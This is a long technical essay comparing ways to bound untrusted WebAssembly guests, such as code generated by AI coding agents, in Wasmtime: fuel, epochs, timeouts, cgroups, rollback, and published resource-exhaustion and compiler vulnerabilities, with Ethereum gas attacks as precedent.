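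With ticks of one millisecond and a deadline of 10 ticks, the guest gets between 9 and 10 ms, because the first tick can come at any moment after the start. It then runs until the next check. A hostile guest can't avoid the checks, since every loop and every call leads to one, just as with fuel. If the host doesn't set a deadline, the guest traps immediately, according to Wasmtime's documentation.

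Unlike fuel, epochs don't stop a program at a repeatable point. The same program with the same input may stop at different places in different runs, or finish in some of them. When Dayal asked for fuel with less overhead, another developer suggested epochs, but Dayal needed repeatable stops.

### What the checks cost

An epoch check only reads a value that rarely changes. With fuel, the guest code must also update its own count as it runs. Crichton, the Wasmtime maintainer, believes that repeatedly reading and writing this count in memory causes most of fuel's overhead, rather than the checks themselves.

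cfallin (2022), in *Add epoch-based interruption for coop*, introduced epochs to Wasmtime in January 2022 and reported that some programs ran about twice as fast with them as with fuel. The gain was largest for programs that branch often, such as SpiderMonkey, a JavaScript interpreter compiled to Wasm. SpiderMonkey's machine code took up 54 MB without any checks, 61 MB with epochs and 68 MB with fuel. Wasmtime's guide puts the slowdown from epochs at around 10 percent, and its reference documentation says that epochs were up to two to three times faster than fuel in some measurements.

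These figures can't describe a typical program. If epochs slow a program by 10 percent and still run it twice as fast as fuel does, fuel must make it take 2.2 times as long as it would with no checks. In 2022 Pepyakin, a developer looking for a faster kind of fuel, measured a slowdown of 24 to 34 percent from fuel on a set of small benchmarks, so removing fuel completely would make those programs at most 1.34 times as fast. The slowdown from fuel therefore depends heavily on the guest program, and host operators who care about it have to measure it on their own programs.

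Even a 34 percent slowdown adds only about 0.7 seconds to a two-second sort, probably less time than the model took to write the program. The slowdown matters much more to a service that runs guests all day, because the service would need a third more processors.

### Checking the count late

Pepyakin needed to know only whether a program finished within its budget, and didn't need results from programs that exceeded it. The proposal, "slacked" fuel metering, keeps the count but removes the checks from the guest's code. The count stays in a reserved processor register, so adding to it doesn't require accessing memory. Another thread interrupts the guest 10 to 100 times a second, and the interrupt handler reads the register and stops the guest if it has exceeded its budget.

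With a tenth of a second between interrupts, a guest running a billion instructions a second can exceed its budget by 100 million. But Wasmtime would also check the count whenever the guest made a host call or returned, so a guest over its budget couldn't affect anything outside, and one that finished over budget would still fail. If a guest exceeded its budget and then crashed, Wasmtime would report that it ran out of fuel. A program therefore passes or fails the same way on every machine. The point at which a guest is stopped varies, and so do the contents of its memory. That does no harm if the host discards the memory, as a database discards the changes from a cancelled transaction, but it makes the method unsuitable for inspecting a stopped guest. Crichton also expected resuming a guest from an arbitrary instruction to be harder than trapping it.

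The proposal stalled before it became part of Wasmtime. About three years later, Crichton couldn't recall why. Another developer explained that their team had left Wasm and built its own virtual machine because it needed properties besides fast metering.

Pepyakin (2022), in *Can async traps subsume epoch-interruptions?*, asked why epochs are needed if a thread can interrupt a guest from outside, since a time limit would then need no checks in the guest's code and have close to zero overhead. Crichton answered that an epoch needs only one counter, while interrupts need an up-to-date list of the threads that are running guests. cfallin's team distrusted interrupts at arbitrary points because of the trouble it had seen with them.

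The developers gave more specific reasons in a later discussion with fitzgen. A guest can move from one thread to another, so an interrupt may arrive after the thread it was sent to has switched to other work. It may also arrive while the runtime holds a lock that the interrupt handler needs, which freezes the thread.

An April 2026 proposal by erikrose keeps the fixed checkpoints but reduces their overhead. At each checkpoint, the guest reads a value from a special page of memory and ignores it. To interrupt the guest, the host makes the page unreadable, so the next read causes a fault that returns control to the runtime. The interruption code was still missing in early May, so the measured overhead covers only the reads.

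| Method | Slowdown | Program | Measured for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 24–34% | small benchmarks | Pepyakin, 2022 |
| Fuel counted but not checked | 10–25% | small benchmarks | Pepyakin, 2022 |
| Fuel counted but not checked, plus epochs | 28–40% | small benchmarks | Pepyakin, 2022 |
| Fuel counted in a reserved register, not checked | about 5% | not specified | Pepyakin, 2022 |
| Epochs | 14.4% | SpiderMonkey | erikrose, 2026 |
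| Reads from a special page | 2.8% | SpiderMonkey | erikrose, 2026 |

Neither developer named the processor, and the programs differ, so the table is more reliable for comparisons within each set of measurements than between them. The epoch figures are consistent with other reports. One contributor to the discussion with fitzgen saw an overhead of roughly 2 to 15 percent across benchmarks, and erikrose's team measured 15 percent on its production workloads.

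### Counting instructions in native code

Fuel needs a runtime or compiler that inserts the count, but processors can count instructions themselves. Most have *hardware performance counters*, which can count *retired* instructions. These are the instructions the processor has completed, excluding any it started on a guess and then abandoned. The kernel can set a counter to raise an interrupt at a chosen total, then stop the program when the interrupt arrives. This works for native code in any language.

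Judges of programming contests count instructions so that the same submission gets the same result every time. The Polish Olympiad in Informatics converts the count into a notional running time. If the judges assume two billion instructions a second, for example, a program that executes 10 billion gets a time of five seconds, however busy the machine was. *Notes about Exectime facilities*, written for contestants at an early trial, said that results on their own workstations would be very similar to those on the judges' server. On a programming forum, Marine7 asked whether a contestant could gain by writing code with fewer but slower instructions. In principle this works, because a slow division counts the same as a fast addition.

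The counters aren't perfectly repeatable. Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2021), in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, found that counts of retired instructions on x86-64 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, were too high and varied between runs, even under strictly controlled conditions. *Deterministic Performance Counter Work* gives the likely cause. When a device or timer interrupts a program, the processor counts part of the return to the program as one of the program's own instructions. The total therefore depends on how many interrupts arrive.

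If each interrupt adds one instruction and a thousand arrive every second, the count for a two-second sort will be about 2,000 too high, out of several billion. A contest judge can ignore an error of this size, but a blockchain can't because every machine must get the same count.

*HPCCFA* (2026) uses the counters to check that a program followed its expected path, and it assumes that the same code always retires the same number of instructions. Weaver and colleagues' measurements contradict this assumption and are stronger evidence, at least for the x86-64 processors they tested.

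Software can't easily correct the error either. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) describes rr, a debugger that records a program's run and replays it exactly, which requires identifying precise positions in the run. Its developers found a similar fault in the counter for branches, and some of the interrupts that caused it weren't visible even to the kernel. They also found that most cloud providers didn't let virtual machines use the counters, partly because the counts can leak information from one customer to another. This may have changed since 2017, so a host should check what its provider offers.

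### Busy machines and half-finished files

The Wasm-only coding agent's designer objects to timeouts because they depend on how busy the machine is, can interrupt a write partway through, and measure waiting instead of work.

A ten-second limit on elapsed time could stop a correct sort just because other programs were using the processor. An epoch has the same weakness, because its counter keeps advancing while other programs use the core. A limit on processor time avoids most of the problem, because the kernel counts only the time the guest spends running. The result still depends on the processor's speed, so the limit isn't as repeatable as fuel.

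The objection that a timeout can leave a file half written is weaker, because a fuel trap can do the same. The trap comes between two instructions, so no instruction is left half done, but the task may be. Suppose the program sorts the million names in memory and then writes the 15 MB result in 229 pieces of up to 64 KiB, each with one host call. If the fuel runs out after 150 pieces, the guest stops between two writes, and the output file holds about two-thirds of the names, correctly sorted. The user may not notice that some 345,000 names are missing. If the program was overwriting the original file, those names are lost, because they existed only in the guest's memory, which the trap discards.

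Fuel is no better than epochs at preventing incomplete files. Both can stop the guest between writes, but neither can interrupt a host call halfway through one, because they stop the guest only at checks in its own code. Killing a native process from outside can be worse, because the kernel may cut a large write short. Fuel does make the failure easier to reproduce, since the guest stops after writing the same piece each time.

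### Undoing an unfinished run

Blockchains avoid half-finished work by undoing the whole transaction. Suppose a contract on Ethereum subtracts 10 coins from one account and runs out of gas before it adds them to another. Every machine restores both balances to their values before the transaction, so the coins don't disappear. The user still pays for the gas, because the machines did the work. The machines can undo the transaction because a contract can change only records that they keep.

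A host can do the same for files. For a single output file, the temporary file described under the fourth view is enough. For a task that changes many files, the host can save a *snapshot* of the folder beforehand and restore it if the guest fails. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that this added 14.5 percent to the running time, about 1.8 seconds per operation. That would nearly double the time for a two-second sort, but the delay is worthwhile if it prevents the loss of the only copy of the list.

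Restoring files isn't always enough. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that many agent services keep a process running inside the sandbox between commands. If the host restores only the files, that process's memory still holds contents that are no longer on the disk. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine also covers memory, but it is slower. The paper estimates that saving or restoring the state of a Firecracker virtual machine takes 120 ms to 2 seconds, compared with 10 ms to 1 second for the file system alone. A Wasm guest that runs once and then traps is simpler to undo, because its memory is discarded and can't be inconsistent with the restored files.

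Snapshots can also miss things inside the folder. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's files but not a `git` history at the top of its workspace, so the agent's commits remain after a rewind. Only 2 of the 82 tasks in its tests had such a history, but real coding projects often do.

Neither method can undo effects outside the machine. If the guest sends an email or starts a rented server before it runs out of fuel, restoring the files won't undo either action. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* suggests that the sandbox should have a reverse for every outside action it permits, such as a request that shuts the server down. An email has no such reverse, so the host would have to hold it back until the run succeeded. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory or other state over time, found any kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and the ability to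 undo outside effects was even rarer.

Either kind of limit can leave a task half-finished. That risk is a reason to add snapshots or temporary files, which let the host undo a run whether a count or a clock stopped it, so it doesn't favor a count over a clock.

### When the guest is waiting

The designer's remaining objection is that a timeout measures waiting instead of work, but this is also the main argument for a timeout. A guest uses no fuel while it waits for a host call. If the list of names were on a network drive that had stopped responding, the guest could wait for a week and still have almost all of its 20 billion units of fuel.

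Epochs don't help here either. The counter passes the deadline, but the guest can't reach its next check until the host call returns. The same thing happens if the guest calls a host function to sleep for a week.

Wasmtime's documentation recommends *asynchronous* host functions, which suspend the guest during a wait and return control to the host. The host can then set a timer for the whole run and cancel it when the time is up, even if the drive never responds. If a host function blocks its thread instead, the timer can't cancel it.

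The timer also depends on the guest giving up control while it computes. An endless loop that never pauses can occupy the thread that should check for the timeout. The host therefore has to use epochs or fuel to make the guest pause regularly so that the thread can run this check. The host still needs the timer to limit how long the guest spends waiting.

Users also care how long they wait, and a fuel limit doesn't fix that. At a billion instructions a second, 20 billion units of fuel last about 20 seconds, but they last more than three minutes if the guest gets only a tenth of a core. A clock limits the wait, but the amount of work a run can do before it is stopped then depends on how much processor time it gets.

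For the sort, a host could use both a count and a clock by setting a fuel budget, making the guest pause after every few million units, and canceling the run after 60 seconds. If the run hits the fuel limit, the developer knows the program did too much work for its budget. If it hits the timer, the machine was busy or the guest was waiting. A host that doesn't need repeatable stops can leave out the budget and use epochs for the pauses, which makes the guest faster.

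In *How to limit guest code execution*, matthew-a-thomas (2026) asked how to make a guest run at a steady rate. cfallin recommended measuring the guest's share in time and using fuel or epochs only to regain control from the guest. Shares of time are easy to add up, since ten guests that each get a tenth of a core need one core, plus the time spent switching between them. Fuel is harder to add up, because some instructions take much longer than others, so a million units a second might take very different shares of a core for different guests.

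matthew-a-thomas still wanted to count fuel. The project was an emulator for an imaginary processor, which might become part of a multiplayer game, and other players would need to be able to check the results on their own machines. A time limit would give each of them a different answer.

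## Does an instruction count bound what the machine spends?

An instruction count can be the same on every machine and still be a poor measure of the resources each one used. Twenty billion instructions might keep a processor core busy for 20 seconds, or a disk busy for months. Supporters of host sandboxing therefore prefer to limit resources directly, for example with a cgroup. Supporters of instruction counting can reply that a host may weight each operation so that the count tracks actual resource use.

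### Two terms to limit

For any one resource, such as processor time, the most a guest can use is

C ≤ (B + L) × w + n × h

Here B is the fuel budget, L is the most the guest can overrun it between checks, and w is the maximum amount of the resource that one unit of fuel can use. The guest makes n host calls, each of which can use at most h of the resource. The formula assumes that the runtime counts fuel correctly.

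If w is one nanosecond of processor time and the guest makes no host calls, a budget of 20 billion units limits the guest to about 20 seconds. Each resource needs its own values of w and h. An ordinary instruction doesn't touch the disk, so w is normally zero for disk traffic, and all the traffic comes from host calls.

Every host call uses at least one unit of fuel, so n can't exceed B + L. The total is therefore finite whenever w and h are finite, but it may still be far too high to protect anyone.

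### The same instruction at different speeds

By default, a division and an addition each use one unit of fuel, although a division can take 20 times as long on some processors. A host can correct this by giving division a higher weight.

Weights work less well for instructions that read memory. A processor keeps recently used data in *caches*, small memories close to the core. A read from the nearest cache takes one or two nanoseconds. If the data is only in main memory, the read is a *cache miss* and can take about 100 nanoseconds.

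Suppose a guest program loops through a chain of addresses, each stored at the location given by the one before. Each pass through the loop uses four units of fuel: one to get the current address, one to load the number stored there, one to save it as the next address, and one to jump back. A budget of 20 billion units therefore allows five billion passes. The same budget lasts 7.5 seconds if each pass takes 1.5 nanoseconds, and more than eight minutes if each takes 100 nanoseconds.

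Ordinary programs differ in the same way. Merge sort mostly reads its data in order, so the processor can fetch the next names before the program needs them. Heapsort, another common method, jumps around in memory and misses the cache more often on a long list. Other guests can also cause misses by pushing a program's data out of a shared cache.

A load has the same weight whether or not it misses the cache. To get a safe limit from weights alone, the host would have to weight every load as a miss, at about 67 units in this example. If a quarter of a sorting program's instructions are loads, the program would then use 17.5 times as much fuel as before. The host would have to raise the budget to let it finish, and a guest that avoids loads could then run 17.5 times longer.

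For processor time, a clock avoids the problem entirely. The eight-minute loop would hit a 60-second timer like any other program.

### Copies and memory growth

The limit can fail much more badly when an instruction's work depends on a number the guest supplies. Suppose `memory.copy` used one unit regardless of length, and a guest ran a five-unit loop that copied a billion bytes on each iteration. At 10 billion bytes a second, the loop would take more than 12 years to use up a budget of 20 billion units.

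By default, Wasmtime closes this gap by counting each byte copied against the budget. The same budget then allows a program to copy at most 20 billion bytes, which takes about two seconds. Copying uses up the budget faster than addition does, because each unit covers only a tenth of a nanosecond of work. Overcounting is safer than undercounting, but a correct program that moves a lot of data needs a larger budget than its running time suggests.

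The fuel Wasmtime deducts for added memory doesn't limit how long the guest keeps it. At one unit per page, a guest could obtain four gigabytes for 65,536 units, about 0.0003 percent of a 20-billion-unit budget. It could then hold all that memory for an hour while waiting on a host call, without using more fuel. Unlike processor time, which is used up as the guest runs, memory is unavailable to others for as long as the guest holds it. A host therefore needs a separate cap on memory, however much fuel it assigns to each instruction.

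### Ethereum's underpriced operations

Most of what is known about instruction prices that attackers can exploit comes from Ethereum. Its contracts can read records stored on each machine's disk, much as a Wasm guest reads files through host calls.

In September 2016, an attacker began filling Ethereum's blocks, the batches in which the network processes transactions, with an operation that returns the size of another contract's code. The network charged 20 gas for it, about as much as for seven additions, but a machine might have to read the other contract's record from disk to run it. The attacker's transactions ran it roughly 50,000 times in a block, for about a million gas. The machines still computed matching results, but they took so long to check each block that the network slowed down.

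The attacker also used an operation that deletes a contract and sends any money it holds to another account. This operation cost nothing, and if the receiving account didn't exist, Ethereum created it. The attacker created about 19 million empty accounts, which every machine then had to store.

Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, proposed new prices in a document called EIP-150, and the network adopted them in October 2016:

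| Operation | Old price in gas | New price in gas |
|---|---|---|
| get the size of another contract's code | 20 | 700 |
| look up an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| read a contract's permanent storage | 50 | 200 |
| delete a contract | 0 | 5,000, plus 25,000 if this creates an account |

At the new rate, 50,000 code-size operations would use 35 million gas, far more than a block allowed at the time. A second upgrade in November let the network remove the empty accounts.

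Ethereum enforced its gas limits correctly throughout. The attacks worked because some operations caused much more disk work per unit of gas than others.

### Searching for the slowest contract

EIP-150 corrected gas prices that an attacker had already exploited. In *Broken Metre*, Perez and Livshits (2020) looked for other mispriced operations. They replayed several months of real Ethereum transactions and found very little correlation between the gas charged and the processor time or memory used. Operations that read stored records were especially hard to price because they ran much faster when the operating system already had the data in memory.

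A limit can still hold when the correlation is poor. If the network overcharged for some operations and undercharged for none, the correlation would be poor, but every block would still finish in time. Whether the limit holds depends on w, the highest resource use per unit, which average transactions don't show.

Perez and Livshits therefore searched for bad cases with a *genetic algorithm*. It generated contracts, measured how much gas each used per second, then combined and randomly altered the slowest ones to produce the next generation. The resulting contracts used gas about a hundred times more slowly than typical ones. Machines with ordinary hardware running any of the major Ethereum programs would have fallen behind the network. The Ethereum Foundation paid the two researchers $5,000 for reporting the problem.

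A search like this gives only a lower bound on w, because it may miss worse cases. A Wasmtime host could run a similar search on its own hardware before choosing a budget, but should still leave a wide margin.

### Prices that need updating

Ethereum has repeatedly had to change how much gas it charges for operations since 2016. As the number of stored records grew, reading one took longer, so an upgrade in December 2019 raised the charge for a storage read from 200 gas to 800. This broke some existing contracts. When a contract sends money in the most common way, the recipient's code gets a fixed allowance of 2,300 gas. After the upgrade, that covered only two storage reads instead of several.

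In April 2021, Ethereum began charging 2,100 gas the first time a transaction reads a storage entry and 100 gas for each later read of that entry. The higher charge for the first read resembles a charge for a cache miss. Every machine still gets the same count, because the charge depends only on what the transaction has already read, not on what the machine has in its cache.

A Wasm runtime could in principle meter memory reads this way, but it would have to record the addresses each guest had used and check that record at every load. That would slow most programs far more than fuel metering does now. The method makes sense for operations that are already slow, such as reading a file.

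Operations whose running time depends on the size of their input still cause problems. Modular exponentiation, a calculation used in cryptography, takes much longer for long numbers. In December 2025, Ethereum raised the price of this operation and limited the length of its inputs.

Wasmtime's developers can't set values like these for every host, because hosts have different disks and offer different functions. Each host's operator would have to measure the values and measure them again whenever the hardware or the runtime changes.

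### A slow disk and an idle processor

The other term in the formula, n × h, is usually harder to control. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage a guest can do through host calls alone in Wasmtime 24.0.0 and Wasmer 4.3.2.

They began with the runtimes' source code. Their tool traced every path from each function a guest can call to the system calls the runtime makes on its behalf, and checked which values the guest could influence. The analysis took about 48 minutes and showed, for example, that a Wasmtime guest can cause the kernel to create and delete files and force data to disk.

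They then wrote guests that repeated one kind of host call and measured how fast a benchmark program on the same machine could still use the disk. One guest forced file contents to disk. The kernel normally keeps new data in memory for a while and writes it out later, but a program such as a database can force the write immediately so that a power cut doesn't destroy a record the user believes is saved.

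These are the results for Wasmtime:

| What the guest repeated | Guest's processor use | Read speed left (MB/s) | Write speed left (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 456.36 | 237.50 |
| forcing file contents to disk | 10.14% | 28.09 | 0.10 |
| creating and deleting files | 4.45% | 6.48 | 4.08 |
| writing in large pieces | 0.88% | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| reading in large pieces | 0.09% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
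| reading in small pieces | 99.89% | 96.03 | 54.22 |

The guest that read in large pieces used almost no processor time but left the disk practically unusable for other programs. When the guest read in small pieces instead, it kept a processor fully busy, but other programs could read more than 2,000 times as fast as they could alongside the first guest. A limit on processor time would restrict the second guest first.

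The tests used one machine with a hard disk. A hard disk must move a mechanical arm to reach different files, so competing requests slow it down badly. Solid-state disks have no arm and also flush data to storage faster, so the losses on a modern server could be much smaller.

The same call can also behave differently in another runtime. When a Wasmer guest repeatedly made the call to force file contents to disk, the benchmark still wrote at 62.85 MB/s, more than 600 times its speed alongside the Wasmtime guest. Yu and colleagues found that Wasmer's version only waits for earlier writes to complete and doesn't make the system call that forces them to disk. An instruction count assigned to the call to suit one runtime would therefore be wrong for the other.

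Wasmer also let guests open network connections. A guest that sent large packets used 2.72 percent of a processor and cut the upload speed available to a test program from about 875 megabits a second to 62.

A guest can use up some resources completely. Linux normally allows 4,096 *pseudo-terminals*, which it uses for command-line windows and remote logins. A Wasmtime guest with access to the machine's device files could take every pseudo-terminal, and then nobody could open a new command-line window or log in remotely. File systems often limit the number of files too, and a guest that creates millions of empty files can reach that limit while most of the disk is still free. The simplest way to protect the pseudo-terminals is to keep device files out of the folders a guest receives, and the sorting program doesn't need them.

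### Can a cgroup account for the work?

While the Wasmtime guest was forcing data to disk, its process used about 10 percent of a processor, but the system was idle only about 75 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute the remaining 15 percentage points to work that other parts of the operating system did because of the guest. They argue that cgroups can't readily restrict this work, since the kernel doesn't count it toward the guest's process.

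This part of the evidence is weaker than the disk measurements. Linux reports time spent waiting for a disk separately from idle time, but the calculation subtracts only idle time. Some of the 15 points may therefore be time spent waiting, when the processor could have done other work. The same doubt applies to the gap of over 40 points for the guest that read in large pieces. The experiments also set no cgroup limits, so they don't show how much of the slowdown a limit on disk traffic would have prevented.

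Yu and colleagues recommend using cgroups to counter guests that consume resources directly, and a file system with quotas, such as XFS, to limit disk space and the number of files. They expect some attacks to get past these measures because the guests still share a kernel.

Blocking the system calls would be impractical because many legitimate programs need to create files and force data to disk. Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how often each program makes them, with a threshold that an expert sets or software learns from normal use. The threshold would have to differ between a database, which forces data to disk constantly, and a sorting program, which may never need to.

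### What fuel would have done

Yu and colleagues discuss fuel but don't measure how much their guests would have used. Their only objection to fuel is that forcibly stopping a guest doesn't suit long-running servers. A host can avoid that by pausing the guest instead.

A rough estimate suggests that the larger difficulty is how slowly such a guest uses fuel. If each pass through the guest's loop uses 10 units and takes 10 milliseconds to force data to a hard disk, the guest uses 1,000 units a second. At that rate, Willison's default of 20 million units would last more than five hours, and the prototype agent's 20 billion would last 231 days. These figures are inferred from assumed speeds, but even if each pass used a hundred times as much fuel, the larger budget would last more than two days.

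The host can deduct extra fuel for the call. If it treats a billion units as one second, it should deduct 10 million for a call that takes 10 milliseconds. The budget of 20 billion then allows at most 2,000 such calls, or about 20 seconds of disk time.

On a machine with a fast solid-state disk, the same call might take a tenth of a millisecond. The fixed fuel deduction would then be 100 times too large, and a program that saved its work often could run out of fuel after a fraction of a second. No single fixed amount can be accurate on machines with different disks. The host could instead measure each call and deduct fuel for the time it took. The deduction would then match the machine's real work, but the count would no longer be repeatable, because it would vary with the disk and with whatever else was using it.

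Even when the host deducts the right amount of fuel for each call, it limits only the guest's total disk use. A guest that makes its 2,000 calls one after another can still hold up every other program for 20 seconds. To share the disk fairly, the host must also limit the rate of use, either by pausing the guest between calls or by setting a disk limit in a cgroup. A developer who needs the guest to stop at the same point on every run could deduct a fixed amount of fuel per call and add the cgroup limit, since slowing a guest down doesn't change its instruction count unless the guest reads a clock.

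### A separate limit on data passed to the host

Host calls can also use up the host's own memory, which the cap on the guest's linear memory doesn't cover. Wasmtime's developers released fixes for this problem in February 2026, after Crichton (2026) gave users six days' notice in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-02-24*.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes several ways for a guest to make the host allocate too much:

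- The guest could keep creating *handles*, the references through which it uses files, connections and other resources. The host has to remember every one.
- It could request a result of any size, such as a huge block of random bytes, and the host would set aside memory for all of it.
- It could make the host hold any amount of data that was waiting to go somewhere else.
- It could pass the host a very large piece of data, which the host would copy. In some situations, the memory needed grew with the square of the size.

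These guests can request a billion random bytes with a few instructions, so a fuel budget would hardly restrict them. Such a request can even stop every other guest in the same process, because a Rust program such as Wasmtime normally aborts the whole process when it can't get the memory it needs.

The fix added four limits. These are the defaults in Wasmtime 42.0.0:

| What the host limits | Default |
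|---|---|
| handles a guest can create for itself | 1 million |
| data copied from the guest in one host call | 128 MiB |
| random bytes returned by one request | 64 MiB |
| headers of one web request or response | 32 KiB |

Wasmtime calls the limit on copied data *host-call fuel*. Despite the name, it is separate from the instruction budget, and each host call gets the full 128 MiB. A guest that makes a thousand calls can therefore pass the host 125 GiB in total, as long as the host releases each copy before the next call. In the formula, the limit applies to h for memory but does not limit n.

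This is a reasonable choice for memory, because the amount in use at one moment matters more than the total. The limit wouldn't affect the sorting program, which writes its 15 MB result in pieces of up to 64 KiB, so each call uses at most a two-thousandth of the allowance. The limit protects a host with many guests less well. If a hundred guests each pass 128 MiB to the host at the same moment, it needs 12.5 GiB for the copies alone.

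Updating to a fixed release before 42.0.0 doesn't prevent these attacks in the default configuration, according to *CVE-2026-27204 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. To avoid breaking programs that already passed large amounts of data, a patch by alexcrichton for Wasmtime 41 sets the new limits very high, with 2 GiB as an example, so each host has to lower them.

According to the advisory reproduced by GitLab, the problem extends beyond WASI to any function that a host offers through the newer component format, if the function accepts text or a list. Host-call fuel limits how much data such a function can receive, but the function may then allocate more memory of its own. The advisory recommends that hosts check their functions for such allocations.

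### Memory that the limit missed

To enforce a memory limit, the runtime has to measure how much memory it is using. A number that takes one byte in the guest can take many more on the host, where Wasmtime may wrap it in a general-purpose object that also records its type. If the runtime counts only the guest's bytes, it underestimates how much memory the host uses.

The developers began adjusting the calculation soon after the February release. Bytecode Alliance's *git-wasmtime* (2026) records a change proposed on March 12 that would count the size of values on the host more accurately. It would also apply host-call fuel to data streams between two guests, because the host temporarily copies that data.

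A larger gap became public in October. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance*, a page that collects vulnerability records, describes CVE-2026-115389. When a host used Wasmtime's general-purpose interface for values whose types it didn't know in advance, a guest could return specially constructed values that used at least about 100 times as much host memory as Wasmtime had tracked. With the default limit of 128 MiB, a single call could therefore use 12.5 GiB or more. The page lists 36.0.16, 48.0.3 and 49.0.1 as the fixed versions.

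Other flaws also bypassed the limits. RustSec's *Guest controlled-size host heap allocation through WASIp3 streams* describes one in the newest version of WASI, where the host copied everything a guest offered to a file or web stream, up to the size of the guest's memory. In another, which stack.watch dates to October 29, Wasmtime capped the number of handles for each component separately, so a guest could get more handles by creating more components inside itself. A third, from November 13, let a guest take up host memory by repeatedly passing itself a reference to a resource it had defined.

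Host calls are harder to account for than instructions. The compiler inserts fuel checks into every guest function by the same rule, so it covers new guest programs automatically. People write host functions by hand, and each function can allocate memory in its own way, so someone has to find every allocation that a guest can influence and count it correctly. A new version of WASI adds more of these allocations.

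A cgroup around the whole runtime process limits these allocations whichever function made them, because the kernel counts all of the process's memory. With a cap of 2 GiB, a guest that exploited the hundredfold error couldn't use up the machine's memory. But the kernel would kill the runtime, along with any other guests in the same process. To avoid that, the host can give each untrusted guest its own process and cgroup. Starting a process takes much longer than the few microseconds Wasmtime needs to start a guest inside one, but the difference is too small to notice for an agent that runs a two-second sort.

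## How far can the boundary itself be trusted?

Fuel budgets, folder handles and memory caps protect a host only if the software that enforces them works correctly. Supporters of Wasm argue that a guest with no direct system calls has little to attack. Supporters of host sandboxing reply that the host must then trust a large compiler to turn hostile code into safe machine code. Both kinds of boundary have had serious flaws, and Wasmtime's developers have documented its flaws in unusual detail.

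### What Wasmtime promises to fix

Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* sets out which bugs the developers treat as security problems:

| Kind of bug | While compiling the guest | While running the guest |
|---|---|---|
| escape from the sandbox | not applicable | yes |
| unsafe use of the host's memory | yes | yes |
| denial of service, such as a crash or an endless loop | no | yes |
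| wrong result without an escape | not applicable | no |

The policy covers fuel. If a host uses fuel to make guests pause, and a guest can loop forever without pausing, the developers treat the bug as a vulnerability.

The exception for compiling matters more for generated code than for most uses of Wasm, because an agent's host compiles new untrusted code all day. A slow compiler is little risk to a company that compiles its own modules once. A guest that makes the compiler loop forever uses no fuel, because the guest hasn't started running. The host therefore has to compile guests under a time limit and a memory cap, as the Wasm-only agent should do with its Rust compiler.

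If a compiler bug made one comparison in the sort return the wrong result, the user could get a misordered list. The developers would fix that as an ordinary bug, not as a vulnerability. They also warn that a host should check any value from a guest before using it in an unsafe operation, even if the host's own programmers wrote the guest.

The policy applies only to *tier 1* features and platforms, which have the project's highest level of support. If a host turns on an experimental feature, a failure in that feature may not lead to a security release.

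### Twelve advisories in one day

On April 9, 2026, Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. They had found 11 in a three-week search with tools based on language models, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). A user reported the twelfth, a minor bug.

Several agents read the source code looking for bugs, then tried to confirm each suspected bug by building a working attack or test case. The developers pointed them mainly at the two compilers and at the parts of the runtime where Rust's safety checks don't apply. Discoveries slowed after the first week, and the agents found nothing new in the third.

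| Where the flaws were | Number | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|
| Winch, the faster compiler | 4 | the guest reaches the host's memory |
| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | the guest reaches the host's memory |
| passing text between parts of a guest | 3 | the host crashes, or its memory is at risk in some configurations |
| elsewhere in the runtime | 2 | the host crashes, or data leaks between guests |

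Two of the flaws scored 9.0 out of 10, a critical rating. One was in Winch, which assumed the upper half of a register was zero when it might not be. Debian's *rust-wasmtime*, which reproduces the vulnerability records, describes a demonstration that reached up to 32 KiB before the start of the guest's memory and about 4 GiB past that start.

The other was in Cranelift on *aarch64*, the 64-bit ARM design used in recent Macs and many cloud servers. The compiled code calculated a memory address twice, once to check that the address was inside the guest's memory and once to read from that address. A compiler bug could make the two results differ, so the guest could pass the check with one address and then read or write at another.

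Neither flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, the combination that production systems have used most. The default settings protected other hosts too. Wasmtime uses Winch only if the host selects it, and the Cranelift flaw affected only hosts that had turned off a default defense against Spectre, a type of attack on processors, according to a copy of the advisory in Julia's *Wasmtime*.

A host could turn off Wasmtime's Spectre defense without meaning to. Wasmtime normally relies on the processor's memory protection to catch some invalid accesses. Debian notes that if a host configures Wasmtime to use explicit checks instead, Wasmtime automatically turns off the Spectre defense.

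Wasmtime's backup defenses reduced the harm from one of the text-handling flaws. By default, Wasmtime reserves 4 GiB of addresses for each guest's memory, even if the guest uses only a little. The flaw let a guest make the host write up to 4 GiB away from the start of that memory. According to stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance*, by default the write would hit an unused address and crash the process. The same write could have damaged another guest's data on a host that had reserved less space and removed the unused regions around it.

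### A proof about an older compiler

Researchers had formally verified the part of Cranelift that contained the critical bug, but the bug still reached users. Cranelift translates a program using *lowering rules*, each of which replaces a pattern of operations with machine instructions. For example, a program may multiply an index by 8, add the result to a starting address and read the number stored there. An aarch64 processor can do this in one instruction, but only for certain multipliers. A rule that uses this instruction must first check that the multiplier is one of these.

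To verify a rule, researchers describe in logic what the original pattern and the machine instructions each compute. An automatic solver then searches for an input for which the two results differ. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule is correct for every possible input, which ordinary testing could not establish. The first paper on this method for Cranelift, published in 2024, showed that the method could have caught an earlier critical flaw, also in a rule for calculating addresses.

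A change in Wasmtime 32 introduced the new bug. The rule tested its multiplier incorrectly, so the compiler sometimes chose the single instruction when it didn't apply. Nobody had added the changes in version 32 to the logical model. The Bytecode Alliance reports that when the developers updated the model in 2026, the solver flagged the same bug that the language-model search had found.

The original proof was correct for the rules it described, but users of Wasmtime 32 and later were running different rules. The developers plan to move the verification into Wasmtime's repository and run it on every change to the rules, which would keep the proof matched to the rules in use.

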